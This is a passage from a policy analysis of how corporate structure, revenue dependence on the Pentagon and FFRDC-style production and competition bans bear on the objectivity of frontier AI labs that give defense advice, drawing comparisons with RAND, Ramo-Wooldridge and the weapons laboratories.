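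A federal statute may also explain whatever candor the weapons laboratories have. It requires their directors to assess the nuclear stockpile every year, and the officials above them must pass those assessments on to the President unchanged. If a director speaks plainly about a faulty warhead, the statute may be a bigger reason than the operator's tax status.

The biggest difference from an AI lab is that the operators of the weapons laboratories had very little to sell. The government owned the buildings and the weapons, and was effectively the only customer for the main product. A favorable report on a warhead did not help Martin Marietta sell it to anyone else. The company's profit from running the laboratory was a fee set by the government, whereas an AI lab profits from selling the product it would be assessing.

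### What the labs have instead

No leading AI lab accepts the nondistribution constraint for its commercial business. Several have used weaker arrangements, which change directors' duties or how directors are chosen.

#### Public benefit corporations

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Google and its parent, Alphabet, are not.

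Delaware's statute requires directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter, but it doesn't specify how much weight each should get. A disinterested and informed board satisfies this duty unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve its decision. The company must also report to its shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but the statute doesn't require the report to be published or audited.

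Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and in a private company they must together hold at least 2 percent of the shares, a stake worth $10 billion in a $500 billion company. Neither the Pentagon, as a customer, nor a member of the public could sue. A stock-market listing would make enforcement easier, because shareholders in a listed company need only 2 percent or $2 million worth of stock, whichever is less. But a listing would also bring in many more investors seeking a return, who may be more likely to complain about too much public benefit than too little.

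Decisions that benefit corporation status has changed are hard to identify, and companies can easily drop the status. Elon Musk's xAI started in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation and had dropped the status by May 2024, as CNBC reported more than a year later. Delaware used to require a two-thirds vote to give up the status, but since 2020 an ordinary majority has been enough unless the company's charter sets a different threshold.

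#### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI has come closest to testing a profit limit at a frontier lab. It began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money for computing. The subsidiary capped investors' returns. The cap was loose, at 100 times the investment for the first round, but any returns above it were to go to the nonprofit.

OpenAI removed its cap on investors' profits in response to investors' demands. SoftBank agreed in March 2025 to lead a funding round of up to $40 billion, on terms that could have halved the total if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025 and replaced the capped interests with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the company and a warrant for more shares if the share price rises far enough.

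The Foundation also kept the right to appoint and remove every director of the operating company. This right doesn't depend on how many ordinary shares the Foundation owns, so selling new shares, including in a public listing, would not by itself remove it. The weakness is that nearly the same people sat on both boards when the restructuring took effect. Directors who approved a decision at the company would be unlikely to overrule themselves at the Foundation.

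Outside enforcement is stronger at OpenAI than at an ordinary benefit corporation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, obtained commitments from OpenAI before they let its restructuring proceed. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. A Foundation committee can require safety measures, including halting a model's release. The attorneys general can sue if OpenAI breaks these commitments, and their involvement has already changed one major decision. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control.

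In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board used its clear legal right to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but it could not run the company without the employees and investors. Nearly all the employees, many of whom were about to sell shares, threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

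#### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic gives a trust some of the power to choose its directors. The trustees hold a special class of stock that carries only voting rights, and they own no other shares in the company. Under the plan that Anthropic published in 2023, this stock lets them elect a growing number of directors, eventually a majority of the board.

The trustees have used their power to appoint directors, including Jay Kreps, a software executive, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. It is harder to tell whether these directors have decided anything differently. There seems to be no public evidence that the trustees made Anthropic's decision to refuse the Pentagon's contract terms. Even if they had, the refusal would show independent conduct rather than independent judgment.

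Enforcement stays mostly inside the company. Anthropic says that the company and sufficiently large, long-standing groups of its shareholders can enforce the trust agreement. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can also change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, which gives investors a way to remove the safeguard. A stock market listing would spread some of the shares among more holders and might make such a vote harder to organize, but it could equally put more shares in the hands of people who never wanted the Trust.

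Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, was one of Anthropic's first trustees. He stepped down in December 2023 to avoid potential conflicts with RAND's policy work, according to Anthropic. Trustees help choose the lab's directors and are not paid in shares, but even that role was apparently too close for the head of an organization that runs FFRDCs.

Under any of these arrangements, a company that listed its shares would have to describe its control rights and the risks they pose to investors, and it could be sued if the description was misleading. That would make quiet changes to those rights less likely. But employees could also sell their shares at a price that moves every day, which would give those evaluating a model for the Pentagon a more immediate stake in good news.

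### Whether a limit on profit would bind a lab

#### A fee cap on defense work

Federal law already caps the fee on cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts, in which the government reimburses costs and adds a set amount. The cap is 15 percent of estimated cost for research and 10 percent for most other work. Congress or the Pentagon could apply a similar limit to advice from AI labs. A lab might well accept, since defense is a small part of its business, although it would dislike opening its accounts to government auditors.

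The cap would be hard to police because the lab's largest costs are shared among all its customers. Suppose the Pentagon pays $30 million for a year's use of a model that cost $1 billion to train, and the computing for that use costs the lab $20 million. If the lab assigns 1 percent of the training cost to the Pentagon, the total cost is $30 million and the lab makes no profit. If it assigns half a percent, it makes $5 million, or 20 percent of cost. Both shares could be defensible, so an auditor would struggle to show that the lab had broken the cap.

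This is less of a problem for advice than for software, because most of the cost of advice is staff time. The Pentagon could cap the fee on a team of engineers seconded to it and require timesheets, which would probably limit their employer's profit on that work. But the cap would do little for objectivity, because the employer would still earn its money from the models the engineers were assessing.

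#### No-profit pricing

A stricter version would follow AT&T's example and allow no profit. The labs have shown they would accept this, at least for a while. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their products to federal agencies for $1, and Google charged agencies 47 cents. Those prices almost certainly did not cover costs.

The labs presumably gave up profit for commercial reasons, not out of concern for impartiality. A low price gets officials used to a product and makes it harder to switch later. It may also worsen the conflict of interest, because a lab that loses money on one contract needs a favorable assessment to win a profitable one later. A center, by contrast, has no follow-on product that its advice could help sell.

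No-profit pricing could pass all three parts of the binding test and still fail to protect the Pentagon. To be useful, it would have to cover later sales that depend on the advice, and a lab would be much less willing to accept that.

#### Charter duties

The Pentagon could also refuse to take advice from a lab unless the lab's charter gave its directors a public duty. OpenAI and Anthropic could easily meet this requirement. Google would have to change the charter of a large listed company, and would probably rather lose the advisory work.

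A breach would be hard to punish. The Pentagon has no right to enforce a Delaware charter, and the shareholders who do have little reason to sue their company for selling the government too many models. The attorneys general could act against OpenAI, but the commitments they obtained concern its mission and safety. A duty to benefit humanity is too general to guide a director dealing with an optimistic accuracy figure in a report to the Air Force.

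A lab could write a narrower duty into its charter, such as a promise to disclose to government customers every known test failure of a model they ask about. That promise would at least be specific enough for someone to notice a breach. But the Pentagon could put the same promise in a contract and withhold payment itself if the lab broke it. A knowingly false statement could also expose the lab to triple damages under the False Claims Act.

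## Sponsor diversification and dependence on one customer

Penalties for false statements may stop a lab from lying to the Pentagon. They help less when an adviser that depends on the Pentagon's money softens a finding for fear of losing it. Sponsor diversification, or spreading income over several funders, is meant to reduce that fear.

### How spreading income protects judgment

Suppose two research organizations each take in $100 million a year. One gets $90 million of it from the Air Force and the other gets $20 million. Both conclude that a new aircraft performs badly, and an Air Force official hints that this could affect next year's funding. If the Air Force left, the first organization would have to dismiss most of its staff, while the second would lose only a fifth of its income. The second organization's managers can therefore more easily leave the finding unchanged.

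Diversification works only if the other funders stay. Four agencies of one government offer less protection than four unrelated funders, because one president can direct all of them. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access immediately. The next day, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use Claude, and the Treasury removed the models by the end of the following week. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes similar steps at many other agencies.

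Diversification can also create conflicts of interest, because each new funder is another party the organization may not want to offend. For example, a center that advised the Air Force while working for an aircraft manufacturer would have the kind of conflict that the FFRDC rules exist to prevent. The most useful additional funder is probably one with no stake in the questions the first funder asks.

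### What the regulation requires

The Federal Acquisition Regulation leaves diversification to the sponsoring agreement, which only has to specify whether the center may take outside work and on what terms. An agreement that banned all outside work would comply with both the old and new texts that Schwabe compares.

The regulation lets several agencies sponsor one center if one of them agrees to be the primary sponsor. This spreads the center's income across more sources a little, but only if the agencies want to share sponsorship.

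The Pentagon's own limits on outside work leave its centers even less room to diversify. Diversification therefore happens mostly in the parent organizations, which run several centers or do other research alongside them.

### RAND's funders

RAND began in 1946 as a Douglas Aircraft project funded by the Army Air Forces. It became a separate nonprofit in 1948 with help from the Ford Foundation, but the Air Force supplied nearly all its income for years afterward. RAND later took on other defense clients and, from the 1960s, did a good deal of domestic policy research.

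RAND now has a much longer list of funders, which includes US agencies, state and local governments, allied governments, international organizations, universities, foundations and private companies. It also operates four FFRDCs for different sponsors. But federal agencies still supplied 92 percent of its US contract and grant revenue in fiscal year 2025, up from 89 percent the year before, according to RAND's *Consolidated Financial Statements*. Contracts and grants brought in $426 million of RAND's $556 million total, which includes donations and investment gains, so federal agencies accounted for at most about 71 percent of the total.

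The Pentagon's share is smaller. Washington Technology's *2025 Top 100* (2025), a ranking of federal contractors, lists RAND with $263 million in federal contracts, including $171 million from defense. The defense contracts would be 31 to 33 percent of RAND's total revenue, depending on which fiscal year the ranking matches. RAND would probably survive losing them, though as a much smaller organization.

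At the end of fiscal year 2025, RAND also had about $376 million in savings that it could use within a year if its board released the investments it had set aside. That would cover a little over eight months of expenses, enough time to look for other work but not to replace the federal government as a customer.

#### The dispute over philanthropic money

Donations have changed more than any other part of RAND's income, rising from $33 million in fiscal year 2024 to $97 million in 2025, or from 6 to 17 percent of total revenue. RAND says it uses philanthropy for questions that may be "too big, too complex, or too new" for its clients. This helps its independence because, as RAND acknowledges, requests from clients and grantmakers largely drive its choice of topics, and a client can avoid unwelcome findings by not asking the question.

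A dispute in 2023 showed that philanthropy can also create dependence. In December, Politico reported that RAND had received more than $15 million that year for work on AI and biosecurity from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. RAND staff had advised the Biden administration on its executive order on AI, which required developers of the largest models to report to the government. Critics suspected that the funder's concern about catastrophic AI risks had influenced the advice. Moskovitz had also invested in Anthropic, one of the companies the order would affect.

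The reporting did not show that Open Philanthropy had dictated any finding, and RAND's leaders may well have held the same views without the money. But the case shows how a funder's share of total revenue can understate dependence on that funder. InfluenceWatch's *RAND Corporation*, a profile on a website run by a conservative watchdog group, gives RAND's revenue for fiscal year 2022 as $356 million, mostly from the federal government. Open Philanthropy's $15 million is about 4 percent of that, which made it a minor funder of RAND as a whole. It could still have been a major funder of RAND's work on AI, and losing its money would have affected the researchers doing that work much more than their colleagues.

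The 2025 accounts raise a similar concern, because RAND has diversified away from the government partly by relying on a few large donors. One unnamed donor accounted for roughly $35 million, or about 68 percent, of the money that donors had promised but not yet paid. Donors also restricted how or when RAND could use about three-quarters of that year's donations.

### Measuring direct dependence

The simplest measure of dependence is one customer's revenue divided by total revenue. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years, or at most $100 million a year if the payments were even. Particle News, a news summary site, puts the company's run rate in February 2026 at roughly $14 billion. (A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year.) The Pentagon's share was therefore about 0.7 percent:

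$100 million ÷ $14 billion ≈ 0.7%

This estimate could be too high, because the Pentagon may have spent less than the contract's ceiling, or too low, because the Pentagon also got Claude through other companies' platforms. According to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*, Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, told the court that the company expected to lose more than $150 million in annual recurring revenue from existing and expected Pentagon contracts. That loss would be about 1.1 percent of the February run rate.

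The choice of denominator matters more than either correction. The same $100 million would be 2.2 percent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, which Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* gives as $4.59 billion, but only 0.2 percent of the $47 billion run rate the company reported a few months after February. A fast-growing lab can become much less dependent on a customer even if their contract stays the same.

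The table compares these figures with those for RAND and for Palantir, the software company that supplies the Maven system. Palantir reported revenue of about $4.5 billion for 2025, including about $1.9 billion from the US government.

| Organization | Customer | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| RAND | US federal government | 92% of US contracts and grants, at most 71% of the total |
| RAND | Pentagon | Roughly 31 to 33% of the total |
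| Palantir | US federal government | About 41% of the total |
| Anthropic | Pentagon | At most about 0.7% of the February 2026 run rate, counting only its direct contract |

By this measure Anthropic is far more independent of the Pentagon than RAND is, and no rule required it to diversify. It depends more on its large commercial customers than on the Pentagon. Financial Express reports that, according to Anthropic's prospectus for a stock-market listing, no customer supplied more than 10 percent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, but the largest five together supplied about 25 percent. Revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion. An average customer among those five would have paid about $1.7 billion over the nine months, more than 20 times what the Pentagon contract could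 have brought in during the same period.

### Customers the government can drive away

The direct measure of dependence covers only the Pentagon's own business with a lab, but the government can also drive away the lab's other customers. It can order civilian agencies to stop buying from the lab or tell defense contractors to stop using its models. Companies with no defense work may also leave because they expect more trouble.

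One can include this indirect exposure by estimating how much revenue the lab would lose from each customer group if the government turned against the lab, then dividing the combined loss by total revenue.

The following figures are hypothetical. A lab earns $10 billion a year, including $100 million from the Pentagon. Under a narrow order, defense contractors stop using its models on Pentagon work, which accounts for a tenth of their spending with the lab. Under a broad order, other federal agencies leave too, contractors halve their spending with the lab, and 5 percent of the remaining revenue goes to rivals.

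| Customers (hypothetical) | Annual revenue ($ million) | Loss under narrow order ($ million) | Loss under broad order ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Other federal agencies | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Defense contractors | 1,500 | 150 | 750 |
| Everyone else | 8,200 | 0 | 410 |
| Total | 10,000 | 250 | 1,460 |
| Share of revenue | | 2.5% | 14.6% |

The Pentagon's direct share is 1 percent in both cases. Most of the possible loss comes from other customers, and its size depends heavily on how broadly they interpret the order.

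#### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic's executives made a similar estimate in March 2026, after the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. According to The Standard, the chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, told the court that the government's actions could reduce 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". He had adjusted the estimate for how likely each customer was to take the broadest reading of the restrictions. A loss of $2 billion would have been 14 percent of the February run rate, or 20 times the share from the direct contract.

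Rao estimated that the company could lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and other customers that depend on the Pentagon. Work for the Pentagon itself accounted for only hundreds of millions of the total. As in the hypothetical, the larger danger was losing customers the government could influence.

Anthropic made these claims while seeking an emergency court order, so it had a reason to be pessimistic. The commercial deals it described also added up to much less than the total. A partner's switch to a rival model for a Food and Drug Administration project removed an expected $100 million in future business. The dispute also disrupted negotiations worth about $180 million with financial institutions, paused a $15 million contract, and led another customer to cut a contract by $5 million. These come to about $300 million if none overlap, and some of the deals could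 still have gone ahead later.

Anthropic was more reassuring outside court, telling customers in a public statement that the designation plainly applied only to the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. The two positions are compatible, because the statement was about what the law required and the court filings were about what worried customers might do. But Anthropic had an interest in calming its customers and alarming the judge, so outsiders should not treat either account as a neutral estimate.

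Later events don't settle the question. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier, which would hide even a large loss of business. Fortune (2026) reported a surge in downloads from people who sided with the company, so consumers may also have replaced some of the lost business. The court blocked the government's actions on March 26, so nobody found out how many customers would have left under a lasting ban.

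#### What revenue leaves out

A lab with high revenue can still be vulnerable if its profit margin is small. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's adjusted operating margin for the third quarter as 11 percent. A 14 percent fall in revenue would have eliminated that profit if costs had stayed the same, although serving fewer customers would have lowered costs somewhat. The company had about $131 billion on hand, a far larger reserve than RAND's, but it had committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing. A lab with commitments that large needs investors to keep believing in its growth, and Rao warned that the government's actions could make raising money more expensive.

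The government can also threaten a lab through its suppliers. The Secretary of War's directive banned defense contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even if it had nothing to do with the military. Anthropic gets computing capacity from Amazon and Google, which also work for the Pentagon. If they had felt obliged to comply, Anthropic could have lost the computers that run its models. Measuring Anthropic's dependence by its revenue would not have revealed this risk. The government can also threaten a lab's income without having a contract with it. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) identifies the government's ability to shut the company down as a difficulty for its stock offering.

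Indirect exposure, though, is mainly a threat to a lab's freedom to refuse work, and less of a threat to the candor of its technical advice, including its test results. The Pentagon can quietly decline to renew a contract without having to prove anything, but a measure that drives away a lab's other customers is public, and the lab can challenge it in court. Officials seem unlikely to go that far over a disappointing test report. They did so with Anthropic after the company refused to drop two restrictions on how the military could use Claude and defended the refusal in public.

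### Dependence inside a company

The 0.7 percent figure covers all of Anthropic, but the people who write technical assessments for the Pentagon may work in a government division whose budget, bonuses and promotions depend on government sales.

According to Anthropic's court filings, the company expected more than $500 million in annual recurring revenue from the public sector in 2026, and more than $150 million of recurring revenue depended on Pentagon contracts. If the first figure includes the second, the Pentagon supplied roughly 30 percent of the public-sector total, which is close to the Pentagon's share of RAND's revenue. The head of the government division could therefore regard the Pentagon as the most important customer even if the chief executive regarded it as a minor one.

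Growth increases the pressure, because a manager who expects rapid growth may worry more about losing future contracts than about losing the current one. Ramasamy told the court that public-sector recurring revenue had quadrupled between December 2025 and January 2026, and that the company had expected it to reach multiple billions of dollars within five years.

An FFRDC can depend on one sponsor even when its operator has many funders. Project AIR FORCE, for example, depends on the Air Force, though RAND has many other funders. Its researchers are safer if RAND can move them to other work when the Air Force cuts a project.

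A lab could protect its advisers in a similar way by guaranteeing their jobs and budget for a few years, whatever the Pentagon decided. If the team cost $30 million a year, the guarantee would cost a lab with $14 billion in annual revenue at most about 0.2 percent of that revenue each year. The lab's other customers make this affordable, but without the guarantee, the team could still be as dependent on the Pentagon as a small defense contractor, even at a very diversified lab.

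The guarantee would not remove the conflict over sales. The advisers could risk offending one customer but might hesitate to report a defect that would also worry all the others.

### A published cap on defense revenue

A lab could promise to take no more than, for example, 5 percent of its revenue in any year from the Pentagon, and publish the actual share. Auditors have a comparable rule. Under the international ethics code for accountants, a firm's independence counts as threatened if one large listed client supplies more than 15 percent of its fees for two years in a row. The code calls for the firm to consider an outside review of its work and normally requires it to give up the client after five years.

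One objection to the cap is that it would have no effect now. Anthropic's direct contract was far below 5 percent of revenue. Third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion implies about $67 billion a year, and 5 percent of that is $3.4 billion, or 34 times the contract's annual ceiling. A percentage cap also allows more dollars as the company grows, so it could permit a very large defense business.

Adopting a cap before it matters still has some merit. A lab can accept one easily while its defense revenue is small, whereas a lab that already depends on the Pentagon will find reasons to raise it. A cap on the division's dependence might be more useful, but it would be awkward to apply because a division created to serve the government will get most of its income there, and the company could meet the limit by moving a few commercial customers into the division.

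The government might also object that a cap could leave it without a tool it needs. If a war began and the Pentagon wanted ten times as much computing from the lab, the lab would have to refuse or break its promise. An emergency exception would solve this, provided the lab had to announce its use and end date. In ordinary times the Pentagon could go to a rival, and Military Times reports that it is already adding suppliers because it had relied too heavily on Anthropic.

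A lab could most easily get around the cap by selling through other companies. The Pentagon began using Anthropic's government models through partners' platforms in March 2025, months before the two signed a direct agreement. A cap that counted only direct contracts would have missed that business, so partners would need to report how much of their use of the lab's model was for the Pentagon. The calculation should also cover the lab's parent company. xAI's parent, SpaceX, launches satellites for the Pentagon, so officials could pressure xAI by threatening the launch business.

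Congress or the Pentagon could make a cap on a lab's sales to the Pentagon a condition of a contract. A lab would accept a loose cap because it would lose no sales, but it would be less likely to accept one strict enough to make it turn sales away. Auditors could detect a breach if partners reported their use. But the Pentagon would be an odd enforcer, since it would be punishing a lab for selling it too much, so it would be better for the lab to promise its shareholders or a regulator that it will keep to the cap.

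Extending the cap to indirect exposure is probably unworkable. Financial Express reports that more than half of the Fortune 500 each spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic. Many large companies do some work for the Pentagon, and a lab that avoided them would give up a large part of its market.

### A duty to disclose the share

It would be easier to require a lab to publish how much it depends on the government. US accounting rules already require a listed company to disclose when one customer supplies 10 percent or more of its revenue. The rules count the federal government as a single customer, but they don't require the company to name the customers it reports. A lab that got 1 percent of its revenue from the Pentagon would have nothing to report, even if the Pentagon supplied most of one division's income.

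A more useful annual disclosure would cover:

- revenue from the Pentagon, including sales through partners;
- revenue from other federal agencies;
- the Pentagon's share of the revenue of the division that advises it;
- an estimated range for revenue from customers that hold Pentagon contracts.

Some contracts are secret, and a detailed list could reveal what the military is doing. Annual totals would reveal much less, and Palantir, which does sensitive work, already publishes its revenue from the US government. If even a total would reveal too much, the lab could publish a range and give the exact number to cleared officials.

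The estimate of contractors' spending would be rough. Public records identify many companies that hold federal contracts directly, but a lab may not know which of its customers are subcontractors or which teams use its models for defense work. This is a good reason to publish a range and explain the assumptions. Anthropic's estimate of a 50 to 100 percent loss from such customers was very wide, but it gave the court more information than the 0.7 percent figure would have.

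A more troubling objection is that disclosure would show officials how much pressure they could apply to a lab, for example if it reported that 20 percent of its revenue came from defense contractors. That risk is real, but officials can probably guess that a large AI company sells to large contractors, and the 2026 dispute shows that they don't need a published figure to act. Investors and other customers know less, so they would gain more from the disclosure.

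Congress could require these figures from any lab that advises the Pentagon, or the Pentagon could require them in its contracts. Labs would probably accept, since reporting would cost little and not limit their sales. A listed company that published false figures could face lawsuits from investors and action by the Securities and Exchange Commission. For a private lab, the Pentagon could require an outside audit and withhold payment until it received one.

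The duty would therefore probably bind, but it would be useful only if someone used the numbers. An official who knew that the division behind a favorable assessment got 30 percent of its revenue from the Pentagon would have good reason to ask for a second opinion. With only the company-wide figure, the official might think the assessors had almost nothing to lose.

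## Bans on production and on competing for contracts

The FFRDC bans on production and on competing for contracts are meant to keep a center from having anything to sell, whereas officials can learn from disclosure that an adviser already does.

### The two rules

The sponsoring agency is responsible for the production ban. Under the current text in the Department of Energy's *Part 35* (2025), an agency that sets up a center or changes its basic mission must not allow quantity production or manufacturing unless legislation authorizes it. Before each renewal, the agency must also confirm that the center still meets the conditions for setting one up, including this ban.

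The regulation does not define "quantity production", but it defines development to include design engineering, prototyping and engineering tests. A center can therefore build one satellite sensor to test the design, but a company has to make the rest.

The no-competition rule belongs in the sponsoring agreement or the agency's own policies. It bars the center, but not its parent company, from competing with non-FFRDCs for federal contracts, except contracts to operate an FFRDC. The center may still answer government requests for information about what it could do, unless the sponsor objects. Schwabe compares this wording with the older version, which referred only to competing in response to a request for proposals. The new wording seems somewhat broader because it covers federal contracts in general.

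The production ban is meant to keep advisers from favoring their own products. Suppose a center designs a radar and could also manufacture it for $5 million each. If the Air Force asks whether to buy 200 of them, a yes could bring the center $1 billion in sales. A center barred from manufacturing the radar earns the same fee for the study whatever it recommends.

The no-competition rule is meant to keep a center from using privileged information against rivals. A center that has read two companies' cost data knows roughly what price would beat them both, so it would have an unfair advantage even if it copied none of their drawings.

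Neither ban would be enough alone, because a center barred only from manufacturing could still use inside knowledge to win study contracts, and a center barred only from bidding could still hope for a production order awarded without competition. The Office of Technology Assessment's *History of the Department of Defense Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* (1995), written for Congress, attributes the centers' objectivity to their having "renounced any possibility of selling products to the federal government" or partnering with firms that do. This explains the rules' purpose, but the agency did not test whether they achieve it.

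### Ramo-Wooldridge and the missile program

At least one for-profit company has accepted a ban of this kind. Simon Ramo and Dean Wooldridge left Hughes Aircraft in September 1953 to start an electronics firm with money from Thompson Products, a maker of car and aircraft parts. In *NASA Oral History*, Ramo (1999) recalled that they had planned to go into commercial semiconductors and computers. Within a week, the Secretary of the Air Force called them in to hear intelligence about a Soviet intercontinental missile, and the government asked them to drop their plans and help assess it.

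The Air Force then needed someone to direct the engineering of its own missile, Atlas. Its scientific advisers thought no aircraft company had the technical depth. In August 1954 the program's commander recommended Ramo-Wooldridge because he expected a new firm with no missile to sell to be technically objective. According to a later review, the firm would direct the work but would be ineligible to develop or produce the missile or any of its components (Secretary of the Air Force Management Study Committee, 1960). These terms were stricter than the FFRDC production ban because they also covered development, but they applied only to missile hardware.

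The firm's staff gave technical advice on which companies should supply the components, but they did not sit on the committees that evaluated the proposals and had no voice in the final decision, according to Air Force/Space Digest (1964).

In return, Ramo-Wooldridge got technical control of a program that soon had the highest national priority. It also got very safe income. *Ghost Metropolis*, a history of Los Angeles, quotes Ramo as recalling that on cost-plus contracts "it was essentially impossible to lose money". The firm grew very quickly. The staff numbers in the table come from *The Legacy of TRW and Space Park* (Hromas, 2008), an unofficial company chronology, and the shares are calculated from those numbers.

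| Year | Total staff | Staff on ballistic missiles | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 | 281 | 170 | 60% |
| 1955 | 1,156 | 760 | 66% |
| 1956 | 2,657 | 1,557 | 59% |
| 1957 | 3,269 | 1,961 | 60% |

The ban had little effect at first because the firm had never sold a missile. The firm also kept its other divisions, which worked on computers, communications and controls.

The Air Force's committee concluded that the arrangement had worked extremely well, in both technical quality and speed. It is hard to say how much the hardware ban contributed to this success, because the program also had ample money, urgent priority and unusually good engineers.

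The arrangement lasted about six years. One problem was that the firm's financial backer, Thompson Products, made missile components. *‘Nonprofits’*, a 1961 account in Air & Space Forces Magazine, notes this conflict. A House subcommittee thought Thompson was clearly interested in Ramo-Wooldridge's commercial potential, and the harshest critics thought the firm put its stockholders ahead of the government. In October 1958 Thompson and Ramo-Wooldridge merged. The missile advisers became a separate subsidiary, Space Technology Laboratories (STL), but their new parent sold missile parts. Manufacturers also resented the advisers for taking over many decisions that manufacturers had traditionally made, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

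The ban concerned missiles, so it also left out satellites. Ramo recalled that his board had approved buying land and building facilities to manufacture spacecraft before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957. People in the missile program reckoned they had 90 percent of what they needed to put equipment into space. The firm won NASA's first spacecraft competition, and Ramo credited its foresight in preparing early. A rival could fairly have complained that the firm had gained its head start by running the government's missile program, though the firm had broken no rule.

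By 1960 the Air Force committee thought that STL had grown far beyond the original plan and that several other companies could now manage such programs. It reported widespread concern that STL could become an Air Force "arsenal" that developed and produced advanced weapons. Some committee members came from companies that might have wanted STL's work, including Hughes Aircraft, which Ramo and Wooldridge had left. Still, the committee recommended keeping the adviser's role and giving it to a contractor that was "basically non-competitive". It wanted that contractor not to compete for experimental systems and new technical approaches, as well as production hardware.

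The Air Force got such a contractor in June 1960, when the nonprofit Aerospace Corporation took over the advance planning and 1,700 of STL's 3,680 employees. STL went on to bid for satellite contracts and build satellites. Its owners had accepted a hardware ban when it cost them little, but once the hardware market was worth more, they kept the part of the business that could sell to it.

### Why a full ban would not bind a lab

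A production ban would force a frontier AI lab to stop selling its main product, whereas Ramo-Wooldridge had no missile business to give up. A lab can run the same model weights, the numbers set during training, for a bank, a hospital and the Air Force. It has no separate defense production line to close, so a ban on producing the model would end its commercial business too.

The Pentagon could not afford to compensate a lab for that. Anthropic's annual revenue, at its third-quarter 2026 pace, is roughly 670 times the most its Pentagon contract could have paid in a year. At Ramo-Wooldridge, by contrast, about three-fifths of the staff worked on missiles. The Pentagon could make a full ban a condition of its contracts, and it would easily notice if a lab kept selling a public product. But the lab would decline the contract, so the ban fails the second part of the binding test.

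A milder ban would stop the lab only from selling models to the Pentagon. Anthropic could survive this because its direct Pentagon business is small. But the Pentagon could then get the lab's advice and not its models, and it presumably wants the models more. The advice would also not be fully disinterested, because a lab that reported a rival's failure on a military test would benefit if the rival's commercial customers heard about it.

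The no-competition rule would also work against the Pentagon's policy of keeping several labs in competition. In a 2026 commentary for Federal News Network, the technology analyst Roslyn Layton argues that this policy gives the department bargaining power. There are only a few frontier labs, and each one that accepted the rule would leave the competition. The department could still buy from that lab without a competition, but it would lose much of its bargaining power.

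### What counts as producing software

Even a willing lab would find it hard to know what the production ban required, because the same model can be both the prototype and the product. A lab that adapts a model to read satellite images for ten analysts can give the same file to ten thousand. With hardware, a prototype and a production run are easy to tell apart, because ten satellites cost far more than one and production requires building a factory.

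Counting every copy of a program as production would make the rule absurd for the centers themselves, which also write software. A center that wrote a program and sent it to 500 Air Force engineers would count as having manufactured in quantity, although it earned nothing from the extra copies.

Counting only the training of a new model as production would have the opposite problem. A lab trains a model once and then sells access to it millions of times. Training looks more like designing a prototype than running a factory, so the lab could claim it never produced anything in quantity.

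Running the model is a better candidate for the equivalent of production. Copying the weights costs almost nothing, but every answer uses chips and electricity, and serving ten thousand analysts takes far more of both than serving ten. The ban could therefore allow trials and forbid a full service. A lab could get around this by licensing the weights for a fee to the Pentagon, which would run them on its own computers.

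Production seems best defined by how an organization is paid, since the ban on it exists to remove a financial interest in the advice. A lab would count as a producer if its income rose when the government adopted its software or used more of it. A center that charged only for its engineers' time would not, however many copies of its software it made. Almost everything a lab sells would count as production under this definition, though.

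The Air Force committee's warning about competition applies here. A lab could harm its rivals well before any sale by persuading the Pentagon to prefer a technical approach that suited its own models. A ban that applied only from the production stage would not cover that advice.

### Narrower bans

A lab might accept a ban that covered only some products, some contracts or some uses of information. The hardware ban on Ramo-Wooldridge was similarly narrow, and the firm operated under it for years.

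#### Weapons and targeting systems

A lab that advises the Pentagon on weapons could agree not to build weapons or targeting systems on its own model. That commitment differs from the restrictions on use that Anthropic defended in 2026. The Pentagon could still use the model for targeting, and another company, such as Palantir, could build the targeting system around it.

The Pentagon could impose the ban in the advisory contract, or Congress could attach it to defense appropriations. The ban would have to define "building." The term would cover training a version of a general-purpose model on labeled images of tanks and assigning engineers to a contractor's targeting tool, but not supplying the general-purpose model itself.

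Such a ban would cost little for a lab that mainly sells general-purpose models. It would cost more for OpenAI, which announced a partnership on counter-drone systems with the weapons maker Anduril in December 2024, and still more for xAI if the ban extended to SpaceX's military business.

The Pentagon would notice a direct sale because it would be the buyer. Subcontracts would be harder to detect because a lab's engineers could work for a weapons maker on a classified program that the official in charge of the advisory contract had no clearance to see. The lab would need to report all its defense subcontracts to one official with access to every program, who could compare the list with the weapons makers' own records. The penalty for a violation could be the loss of the advisory contract.

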